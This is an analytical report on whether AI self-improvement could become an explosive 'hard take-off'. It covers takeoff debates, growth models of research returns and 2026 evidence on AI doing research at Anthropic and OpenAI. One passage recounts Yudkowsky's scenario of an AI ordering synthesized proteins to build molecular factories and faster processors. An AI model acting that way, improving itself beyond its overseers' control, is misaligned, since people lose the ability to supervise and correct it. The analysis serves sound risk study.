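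Christiano replies that evolution didn't select for the ability to produce technology. A process can smoothly improve what it selects for while other abilities change abruptly, and chimpanzees are bad at engineering partly because they weren't selected for it. People who build AI will select for usefulness from the start, so he expects usefulness to rise more smoothly. He makes a similar point about universality, the ability to keep learning across any subject. If it is very valuable, designers will give up speed or accept higher costs to get it early, and the first systems to have it will be weak.

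In a discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky replied that evolution, whatever it was selecting for, found a design that generalises very widely, so such designs exist and researchers might find one too (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He also denied that a machine with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the effect. His example was the Wright brothers, whose earlier prototypes didn't fly 80% slower than their first aeroplane. He accused Christiano of treating smooth progress as the default and then explaining away each exception.

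*Continuing the takeoffs debate* divides Christiano's reply into the claim that human progress would have been less abrupt if evolution had been selecting for culture all along, and the claim that people will keep selecting for whatever makes AI more capable. The first claim depends on whether simple changes could have made chimpanzees much better at culture. If so, evolution missed an easy improvement, and engineers looking for it would probably find it while their systems were still weak. If not, the human design is hard to reach, and engineers might reach it late and suddenly. Nobody can test this, so the example of chimpanzees and humans shows that a leap is possible but not how likely one is in AI.

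Some of the gap between humans and chimpanzees may not be due to better brains. Yudkowsky raised this objection to his own view in 2013. There are far more humans than chimpanzees, and humans can pass on what they learn, so the individual human brain explains only part of an achievement like nuclear power. Learning to accumulate knowledge might be a one-time gain for a species. Language models already have much of the benefit, because they learn from text written over centuries. Yudkowsky replied that humans may have only just crossed that threshold, and that he was extremely sceptical that every important threshold was already behind us.

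Sudden leaps seem to be uncommon in technology. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives a low base rate for large ones. An essay from Reducing Suffering suggests a reason: flight and nuclear weapons rest on fairly simple physical principles, but software has many parts that interact in complex ways. If a system's performance were the sum of 100 equal parts, doubling one would raise the total by only 1%. Later in his debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano added that small ideas rarely have a big impact without a lot of further work, especially in large industries where many people are already looking for them. Yudkowsky's counterexamples included AlphaGo, which he said broke the trend in computer Go with little new technology.

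The history of language models fits Christiano's view of universality better. In 2021 Yudkowsky described OpenAI's GPT-3 as having a "weirdly shallow kind of generality", because it could handle a wide range of problems in text but was, in his view, less intelligent than a chimpanzee. Fairly general systems had therefore arrived while they were still weak, and companies have been selling and improving them ever since. A single ability can still jump between releases, but the others don't always improve with it. In the September 2026 tests, Astra scored 6 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the main index and went from 40% to 59% on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, but did slightly worse on a set of professional tasks.

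This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who had allowed that other kinds of AI might come first and "hang around for a few years". He thought these systems were learning shallow patterns from enormous amounts of data and that a deeper kind of generality had yet to be found. His view is hard to test because almost any record of gradual progress is compatible with a threshold that nobody has reached yet. A new model that did far better on nearly every test with little extra computing power would be evidence for such a threshold.

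If there is such a threshold, the gradual rise of language models might make crossing it more dramatic. Yudkowsky pointed out that primates couldn't write code or do precise arithmetic when they began to think deeply. A machine that began to think deeply now would already have those skills, and data centres could run thousands of copies of it.

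## Could self-improvement become explosive?

I. J. Good thought that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion, but their progress might hold steady or slow down. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that positive feedback does not by itself imply runaway growth. The outcome depends on whether AI's contribution to research grows faster than the research gets harder.

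### Bostrom's ratio

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom put the comparison as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one more unit.

The ratio is compatible with almost any pattern of growth, depending on how recalcitrance changes. Suppose an AI does all the work of improving itself, so that optimization power is proportional to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially and every doubling takes the same time. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, each doubling takes twice as long as the last. If recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and in the equation intelligence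 reaches infinity in a finite time.

Bostrom's argument for an explosion relies on falling recalcitrance, meaning that intelligence becomes easier to improve. According to *Summary*, a forum post that condenses the philosopher David Thorstad's paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, Bostrom inferred this from the history of hardware and software, which suggested a doubling every 18 months. But a steady doubling time implies falling recalcitrance only if effort stayed constant, and effort grew. The number of Americans in computer programming jobs increased about twelvefold between 1970 and 2014, according to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson.

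Intelligence also has no agreed unit, and the choice of unit can change the answer. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) studied the chess program Stockfish in *Estimating Idea Production*. On the conversion they used, halving the computing power Stockfish needs equals a gain of about 99 points on the Elo scale, the usual rating for chess players. A program that became twice as efficient every year would therefore improve exponentially in computing power but by a steady 99 points or so a year in Elo. Its measured recalcitrance would depend on which unit was used.

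### A model with fixed hardware

Economists avoid some of this trouble by measuring how much research a given set of chips can do. Suppose that nobody adds any chips, and call the software level S. If S doubles, the same chips do twice as much research, either because twice as many AI researchers fit on them or because each one gets twice as much done. Let E be all the research effort that has ever gone into the software. The model then needs two assumptions:

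1. Software improves with cumulative effort according to S = kE^r, where k is a constant. The returns parameter, r, is the number of times S doubles when E doubles once.
2. AI does all the research, so effort accumulates at a rate proportional to the software level: dE/dt = aS, where a is another constant.

Doubling S means multiplying E by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the last. But the chips now do twice as much research in a day. Each doubling therefore takes

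2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is above 1, this number is less than 1 and progress speeds up. If r is below 1, progress slows down. At exactly 1, growth is exponential.

Forethought illustrates the two cases with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, researchers know enough to run two such AIs on the same chips. If the second doubling needs six papers and the third needs eighteen, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles. If the second doubling needs only three papers and later ones rise by the same half each time, the second takes six weeks, the third takes less, and the whole infinite series is over eight months after it began. Research gets harder in both cases. In the second, the number of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty. (The value of r is about 0.6 in the fizzle and 1.7 in the explosion.)

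No real process can double infinitely often, so the model must stop applying by the date at which it predicts infinity. For earlier dates, it gives definite numbers. The table assumes the first doubling takes 90 days and shows when a doubling would first take less than 100 hours, Vinge's figure for a hard take-off.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Doublings before one takes under 100 hours | Time until then | Improvement in software by then |
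|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | Never happens | – | – |
| 1 | The same | Never happens | – | – |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 27 | 26 months | 134 million times |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 9 | 10 months | 512 times |
| 3 | 37% shorter | 7 | 8 months | 128 times |

Ninety days is an assumption, but not an extreme one. Forethought estimates that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months in early 2025, and guesses that fully automating AI research might cut the doubling time to a month or two.

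### What this means for a take-off in hours

If the first doubling takes 90 days, a take-off cannot happen in 100 hours, whatever the value of r. Even if improvements never got harder to find, each doubling would take half as long as the last, and the whole series would take 180 days. Doublings would take only hours near the end, after months of slower ones.

A thousandfold improvement within 100 hours of automating research would need a much faster start. At r = 3, the first doubling would have to take about 37 hours. At r = 1.2, it would have to take about 16 hours, because each doubling would be only slightly shorter than the last. AI research would need to be moving at roughly a hundred times its 2025 pace on the day machines took it over.

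If the initial doubling time is 30 days, everything happens sooner, but the pattern is the same. Doublings would take less than 100 hours after about ten weeks at r = 3, and after about eight months at r = 1.2. Both are still very short times for a government or a school system, and both would meet the looser definitions of a hard take-off, which allow for months.

Such a run could seem more sudden to outsiders than to the company's own staff, who would have months to notice progress accelerating. If the company kept its best systems to itself, people outside might learn of the run only in its last week, and to them it would look much like the event Vinge described.

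The model is also generous in assuming that twice as many researchers produce twice as much. Some of them will duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way, which economists call the "stepping on toes" effect. Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found it to be fairly strong. They write the growth rate of a technology A with research input I as

(1/A) dA/dt = θA^(−β)I^λ

where θ is a constant, β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and λ measures how well extra researchers add to each other's work. The returns parameter is r = λ/β. Once AI supplies all the research, each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last, which is the earlier formula if λ is 1. A lower λ doesn't move the threshold at r = 1, but it makes the acceleration gentler. With λ at one half and r at 3, it would take 14 doublings and 14 months, rather than seven doublings and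 eight months, to reach doublings of less than 100 hours.

### How large is r?

No fully automated AI laboratory exists, so researchers can't observe r for one. They estimate it from human work instead, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the effort behind it has grown. Erdil and colleagues made this comparison for several fields.

| Field | Data on progress | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
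|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | Efficiency doubled every 9 months, 2012–2022 | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Doubled every 11 months, 2015–2019 | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers | Doubled every 2 years, 1997–2018 | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | Doubled every 6.3 years, 1998–2018 | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Stockfish | 255 readings of playing strength, 2013–2024 | 0.8 | About 0.6 to 1.1, from the standard error |

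Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above it, and that estimate has the weakest data. Erdil and colleagues inferred its two-year doubling time from the usual two-year figure for hardware and a statement that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware. For each of the first four fields, they had only one average rate of progress, and they measured effort by counting the people who had published on the subject, so r depends on whom they chose to count.

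Stockfish has much better data, because its developers log both the program's strength and the number of tests they run each day. It is the only field in the table with a central estimate of r below 1, but the result depends heavily on the method. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, and dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the estimate from a full statistical fit. Dividing growth rates works only when both series have been growing steadily for a long time.

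Forethought gave the computer-vision figure the most weight because, of these systems, vision systems are the closest to modern AI. It then raised the estimate to a best guess of 1 to 4, for two reasons. Techniques that improve a model after its main training multiply the gains from better training, which might as much as double r. New abilities, which efficiency figures don't measure, might double it again. Forethought lowered the guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware, because past researchers had ever more computing power for their experiments, which may explain some of their success.

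That last range runs from a clear fizzle to doublings that each take 29% less time than the one before. The adjustments behind it are judgements rather than measurements, and each is as large as the gap between a fizzle and an explosion. Forethought concludes that an explosion is "at least decently likely" if hardware stays fixed and people don't intervene, but that nobody can be confident either way.

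More recent data have not narrowed the range much. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how fast AI software is becoming more efficient. They range from a factor of 2.5 a year for the main training stage of large models to a factor of ten a year for the whole process of building a model. The same survey estimates that staff at the leading companies is growing by a factor of two to three a year, and chips by a factor of 3.3. If total research effort triples each year, the shortcut gives values of r between about 0.8 and 2.1, but it has all the same faults here as it did for Stockfish.

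Cunningham and colleagues also show that r alone doesn't decide the matter. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers or chips. For this to happen, the product of three numbers has to exceed 1:

- the return to research, which is r;
- the percentage by which research effort rises when AI becomes 1% more capable; and
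- the percentage by which AI becomes more capable when its software becomes 1% more efficient.

In the simple model, the second and third numbers multiply to 1. But their product could be well below 1 if AI does only some of the work, or if researchers also need chips for experiments. If the product were one third, for instance, r would have to exceed 3 for progress to speed up.

Cunningham and colleagues applied the condition to present systems, measuring ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, the researchers estimate that the actual figure has been around 9% since AI coding agents appeared, and they think it has been rising.

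This figure covers a period when people still direct and do much of the research, so it is compatible with an r above 1. It is evidence against a runaway having already begun, but not against one beginning once machines can do the remaining work. Cunningham and colleagues stress that their data and model are very uncertain, and the gap between 9% and 15% is not large compared with the disagreements over how fast software is improving.

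### How the run would end

Software can't improve for ever on the same chips, because any task needs some minimum amount of computation. So r must eventually fall to zero, at which point further effort achieves nothing. How much software improves before then depends on how far the earliest fully automated systems are from that limit.

If software could become at most 10,000 times as efficient, doublings near that limit would take about eight hours at r = 3 and about three weeks at r = 1.2. Reaching 100-hour doublings at r = 1.2 would require a 134-million-fold improvement, far beyond the limit. If the limit were only a hundredfold improvement, none of the runs in the table would reach 100-hour doublings.

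Returns would probably decline well before the limit. If r started at 2 and dropped by 0.1 after each doubling, and the first doubling took 90 days, software would improve about 4,000-fold in less than a year. No doubling would take less than nine days, and doublings would start to lengthen again after the twelfth. The change would be enormous by ordinary standards, but doublings would never come close to Vinge's pace.

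Forethought sees no good reason to think that the limit lies just above human level. People are presumably the first animals clever enough to do science, not the cleverest possible ones. The first AI able to automate research will also probably have used far more computation in training than a human brain uses while growing up, so there should be room to make training more efficient. The brain's example shows that more efficient learning methods exist, but not that researchers could find them at a steady rate or that they would run well on chips designed for something else.

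A run might also stall because AI is good at improving only some parts of the work. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. Suppose a model's training consists of two necessary processes, each using half the computing power, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI cut that process's computing power almost to zero, training would be only about twice as efficient overall. They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as making existing code run faster, and less with new model designs, which take many resources to test. Some of the easier gains are also limited. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

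In a related scenario, AI's ability to make AI software more efficient might improve faster and faster while its other abilities improve slowly, perhaps because they depend on data that nobody has collected. Cunningham and colleagues find this plausible because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation tasks. An AI like this could pass any threshold for r without becoming a superintelligence.

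### Yudkowsky's case for high returns

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky framed the question in terms of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much more thinking an AI gains by using its thinking to improve itself. He introduced the idea with the example of the first nuclear reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi's team started at the University of Chicago in December 1942.

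A fission reaction depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction levels off if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Fermi's team withdrew a neutron-absorbing rod a few inches at a time until k reached 1.0006. The number of neutrons then doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down.

The doubling took as long as two minutes because the reaction could not sustain itself without the roughly 0.6% of neutrons that emerge late, from the decay of short-lived fission products. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had been enough on their own to give the same k, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second.

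Yudkowsky's uranium example separates the question of whether a process feeds on itself from the question of how much time passes between rounds, which discussions of an explosion tend to merge. He warned that uranium atoms are not intelligent and that he was not arguing by analogy. Still, an AI that had to train a successor for two months before gaining any benefit would be like a reactor that depended on late neutrons. Forethought suggests that developers could use some of their gains to shorten training. If software became 30 times as efficient, they could cut a two-month run to 20 days and still have a tenfold gain left for a larger model. Even 20 days, though, is almost five times as long as Vinge's entire take-off.

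Yudkowsky laid out three positions on the size of the returns. In the most pessimistic, which he called the "intelligence fizzle", an AI that puts an amount w of thinking into improving itself gains only the logarithm of w. If w is a million, the gain is about 14, and reinvesting that 14 adds almost nothing. In the middle position, which he attributed to Hanson, the world economy has long reinvested its discoveries at a roughly constant rate, and AI would gradually raise that rate. World output might eventually double every few months, but no single AI would matter much. Yudkowsky defended the third position, in which one AI improves itself on a short timescale without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

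He relied partly on human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as it might have if each step in intelligence were exponentially harder than the last. He called this summary "incredibly oversimplified" but thought a more careful analysis led to roughly the same conclusion. If so, it is good evidence against the logarithmic view over that range of brains. However, it doesn't establish a value for r, since a process with an r of 0.7 would also avoid such a steep rise in difficulty while still slowing down.

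He also argues that human history lacks the most important part of the self-improvement loop. Farming, science and computers all produced wealth and knowledge that people reinvested, but nobody could use them to get a larger brain, faster neurons or better low-level mental routines. An AI could make the equivalent of all three improvements. Past economic growth would then be a poor guide to what happens once a mind can improve itself.

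This is a strong reply to anyone who expects the old growth rate to continue merely because it is old. The model with fixed hardware includes the missing step, because better software immediately produces more research, but growth in the model still fizzles out if r is below 1. Yudkowsky shows why the loop might be much stronger than anything in human history, but the size of the returns still has to be measured. He himself presented the subject as an open problem in 2013 and said that people didn't understand minds nearly as well as Fermi had understood neutrons.

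His own fast scenario also includes a wait. After using up the immediate improvements, the AI designs proteins and emails the DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which promise delivery within 72 hours, or nearly three-quarters of a 100-hour take-off. It then uses the proteins to build molecular factories and faster processors.

### Thorstad's objections and the replies

Thorstad thinks the case for an explosion is surprisingly weak. He argues against the hypothesis that machines will increase their own general intelligence at an accelerating rate, for a sustained period, until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers this an extraordinary claim and says people should give it a very low probability until they have many excellent reasons to believe it.

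One reply, in a comment on *Summary*, is that acceleration is the normal pattern of history. David Roodman's 2020 work suggests that the world economy's growth rate has risen over thousands of years as the economy has grown, so further acceleration would not be extraordinary. But growth over recent decades has been roughly exponential, as Yudkowsky notes, so the acceleration has not continued lately. The historical pattern makes an explosion seem less outlandish but gives little reason to expect one soon.

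Thorstad's main empirical point is that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, while growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15%. He adds that even a small decline in research productivity becomes large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

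The best-known evidence of this kind comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who in 2020 compared research effort with results across the American economy. Erdil and colleagues reanalysed their figures. From 1948 to 2014, research input grew by 5.15% a year, while total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, grew by 1.41%. Bloom and colleagues' central estimate implies an r of about 0.32. If AI software had the same returns, an explosion would be impossible. If the first doubling took 90 days, the second would take 13 months and the third nearly five years.

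Those figures support the estimate less than they seem to, because research input and productivity both rose so steadily that it is hard to tell whether one drove the other. Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of data are worth about three independent observations for separating the effect of more researchers from that of ideas becoming scarcer. They could not rule out that this measure of research had no effect on productivity. If research does drive productivity, as most people would assume, their own estimate of r is about 0.25, close to the original. The doubt is whether Bloom and colleagues measured the right kind of effort.

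A more basic reply is that ideas can get harder to find while progress speeds up. At r = 3, the tenth doubling after the first takes ten times as much effort as the first did, but by then the same chips do about 1,000 times as much research. At r = 0.7, the tenth takes about 20,000 times as much effort, so a thousandfold increase in research is far too small to keep up. The difficulty compounds, as Thorstad describes, but so does the capacity for research. His examples show that research gets harder, which nearly everyone in the debate accepts, but not that it gets harder fast enough to keep progress from speeding up.

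For computer chips, Thorstad points to the rising cost of semiconductor plants, the heat that circuits give off and transistors only about ten atoms across. Yet Davidson had earlier estimated that the cost of computing power halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending, and about five times for the graphics chips used in AI. He thought both figures might be too high. Even if they were double the true values, chip research would have had returns far above 1 for decades, despite being a standard example of ideas becoming harder to find. Research on drugs and crops has had much lower returns. AI software could resemble chips or these other fields, and estimates made directly from software lie between the two.

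Thorstad also argues that a process can go no faster than its slowest part, so a single bottleneck could halt an explosion. The growth spurt in Cunningham and colleagues' model is an exact version of this objection. How much a bottleneck matters depends on its share of the work and on whether AI can find a way round it. In the example with two equal processes, the gain stops at a factor of two. If the slow process used only a thousandth of the computing power, the gain would stop near a factor of a thousand.

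His objection about measurement is harder to answer. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power have brought only steady gains in performance. The number of transistors on a chip rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, but it would be strange to say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. Advocates who predict that machines will be orders of magnitude more intelligent than people therefore need to explain what that means.

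The commenter who cited Roodman largely accepts this and argues that the best case for an explosion depends on the price of a year's worth of expert research, not on measuring intelligence. If investment in AI lowers that price fast enough, machines could soon do vastly more intellectual work than people, however clever each machine was. The model with fixed hardware takes a similar approach, since S measures research rather than intelligence. But this approach doesn't show how much the quality of the minds would improve. Without a large improvement, there would be a great deal of research but no posthumans in Bostrom's sense.

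Thorstad makes a similar distinction in his reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued that small differences in ability can lead to large differences in design. Alan Turing, for example, may have been only somewhat more capable than his peers, but he helped to invent the computer and they did not. Thorstad answers that Turing is a single data point from the early days of computing, when there was still plenty to discover. Some of Turing's peers may also have been more intelligent than he was but worse at designing computers. An AI could likewise become very good at designing AI without becoming much wiser about anything else.

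Other commenters on *Summary* asked why the growth has to last, since a few days might be enough. A reply defending Thorstad compared a short burst with the growth of the world's population between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. This comparison confuses elapsed time with the number of doublings. The population grew about sixfold in those two centuries, which is fewer than three doublings. At r = 3, if the first doubling took 90 days, software would double seven times in eight months.

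## Is the feedback loop already running in AI research?

AI systems now do some of the research that produces their successors, so a feedback loop of some kind exists. It is a runaway only if the speed-up itself keeps growing. A company could hand nearly all its programming to AI and still speed up its research only slightly, if its researchers mostly wait for experiments to finish. Its research could also double in speed and then stay at the new speed for years.

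*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement more strictly, as a sequence of systems in which each must help produce a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly says that AI doing more work is not evidence of such a process.

### How much of the research AI does

By mid-2026 Anthropic's Claude was writing about 80% of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Each engineer was also adding roughly eight times as much code a day as in 2024, according to an Anthropic figure cited by Cunningham and colleagues. That need not mean eight times as much progress. Claude wrote code faster than people could review it, so review became the constraint. The company called this a textbook case of Amdahl's law, under which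 speeding up one part of a job saves at most the time that part used to take.

Anthropic also estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it.

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that people direct and that can complete clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would keep a skilled researcher busy for several days. By OpenAI's own measurements, AI agents, which are programs that work through a task in many steps, were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in its research organisation by mid-August. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the total human working time. The median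 researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, although OpenAI counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or maintain equipment.

eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures the work people hand to agents, not the number of researchers agents could replace. Ten agents that each spend an hour on the same failed idea add ten hours to the total.

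The success rates are more informative. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had done what researchers asked, and left out tasks with an unclear outcome. Success generally became more common between January and July, but people had to step in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This casts some doubt on whether the agents meet the definition of the intern, which includes tasks of several days, because an agent that needs help with a one-day task will probably need more help with a three-day one.

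Other signs of change at OpenAI are harder to interpret. Researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any other month since records began in January 2025, but they also had more computing power. Several teams saw attendance fall at their office hours for colleagues with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Agents seem to have removed a real annoyance, though nobody has measured how much time researchers used to lose to it.

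Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. OpenAI's staff still set research priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up a system. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, describes much the same division of labour. Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but it was much worse at choosing goals. Models in which an intelligence explosion happens usually assume that AI does all the research, but at both companies people still chose the research goals.

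### How much faster the research goes

In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). That was twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with another model.

Even if each person were right, the company would not be moving 12 times as fast. If half of a project's time went on experiments that run no faster than before, a twelvefold gain in the other half would make the whole project about 1.8 times as fast. *My picture of the present in AI* applies similar reasoning to a smaller gain, starting with engineers working 1.6 times as fast and ending with AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only some of the labour, better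 algorithms also require computing power for experiments, and algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress, with the rest coming from larger training runs and more data.

People may also misjudge their own gains. METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, has found it difficult to get well-calibrated answers to questions about them. In May, METR (2026) criticised the sample size, wording and coarse questions of a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report.

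METR later tried to measure the speed-up from inside Anthropic, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

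METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The findings rely heavily on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

The estimate varies a good deal with the data and the method:

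| Estimate | Pace compared with earlier | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's document for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks earlier | At least 1.5 times | Mowshowitz |
| Anthropic's document for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 times | Mowshowitz |
| METR, including newer unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Mowshowitz |
| METR, across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Bot Mutiny |
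| METR, including every developer's models | 1.4 times | Bot Mutiny |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it | Mowshowitz |

METR offered two explanations for why the figure is lower when every developer's models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth and inflate the 1.9 figure, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. The index also favours tasks that a computer can mark. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define.

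METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's guess that about 80% of the current acceleration came from using AI. If that share applies to the increase in speed, Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

AI probably contributed less to the acceleration at first. METR thought that other factors had contributed to it in late 2025. Claude Mythos Preview did unusually well in the spring of 2026, but *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic as saying that it interviewed the people responsible for the key advances and confirmed that they had made them without significant help from AI. A good year for human ideas could therefore explain part of what looks like feedback.

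Outsiders can check little of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. He said that explaining the speed-up could help other companies go faster (his full statement is in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

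Anthropic told the public in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but "not yet by a factor of 2", according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In the private version of this account, the company put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from numbers in that version that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

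A doubled pace on the index could mean that software is improving more than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and software efficiency about threefold. Index scores rise roughly with the logarithm of their product. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the product grows 13.5-fold, and doubling the pace on the index would require it to grow 13.5 × 13.5, or about 180-fold. With compute still growing 4.5-fold, software efficiency would have to grow about 40-fold a year, doubling about every ten weeks.

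That is a generous reading, since good data on training compute since 2024 are scarce and some of the gain on the index may come from training on the kinds of task it contains. Even so, ten weeks is about seventeen times Vinge's 100 hours.

### Is the speed-up growing?

The estimates from Anthropic and METR rose from at least 1.5 to 1.7 to 1.9 within about two months, but this may not mean that the speed-up is itself growing. Each estimate compares a recent stretch of progress with an earlier one, and the 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 mainly because METR added the newest unreleased models. Those models did better than the older trend predicted, which is some evidence that progress was still speeding up. But the same result would be expected if the pace had doubled once and more data had made the doubling easier to detect.

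On a graph of the index, a single doubling of pace makes a straight line twice as steep, while runaway acceleration makes the line keep getting steeper. Anthropic has not built enough models since the change to tell the two apart.

Publicly available models show less evidence of acceleration than internal ones. Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress. Todd wrote in the spring, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that it was too early to tell, because Mythos was a single data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute. Anthropic has since finished training three more models, between July and October, and a single jump fits the data less well when they are included. None of the three was on sale when METR published.

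METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, can't show whether the feedback loop is already running. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR put Mythos Preview's horizon at "at least" 16 hours, which Anthropic notes was near the upper limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. Because that figure is a lower bound, it can't show whether growth is steady or speeding up, however long the earlier record is.

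### The calculation behind "not yet"

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each index point raises research productivity by about 9%, below the 15% needed for the feedback to sustain itself. They derive the 15% from a gain of about seven points when software becomes three times as efficient, and from a returns parameter, r, which they set at 1 because software efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year.

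When r is 1, making software three times as efficient takes three times as much cumulative research effort. To keep progress from slowing, the seven points gained from one tripling must therefore make research about three times as productive. They roughly do if each point raises productivity by 15%, but if each point raises it by only 9%, research becomes about 1.9 times as productive and progress slows.

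The answer is sensitive to r, because the required percentage is about 1/(6.5 × r). If r is 0.8, each point must add about 19%. If r is 2, each point must add only about 8%, so the estimated 9% would already be enough. The estimate equals the required percentage when r is about 1.7, which is within the range of existing estimates of r. So "not yet" is a central guess and could easily be wrong.

Some newer evidence suggests that r may be lower. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, each unit of progress is taking more effort than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, and r is lower. Nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on such agents compared with researchers and experiments. The 9% also depends on engineers'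 reports of their own productivity, which METR considers weak evidence.

### Naam's case against a runaway

The technology writer Ramez Naam read the same laboratories' figures much more sceptically. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September, he estimated that the feedback would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that feedback less than twice as strong would be enough.

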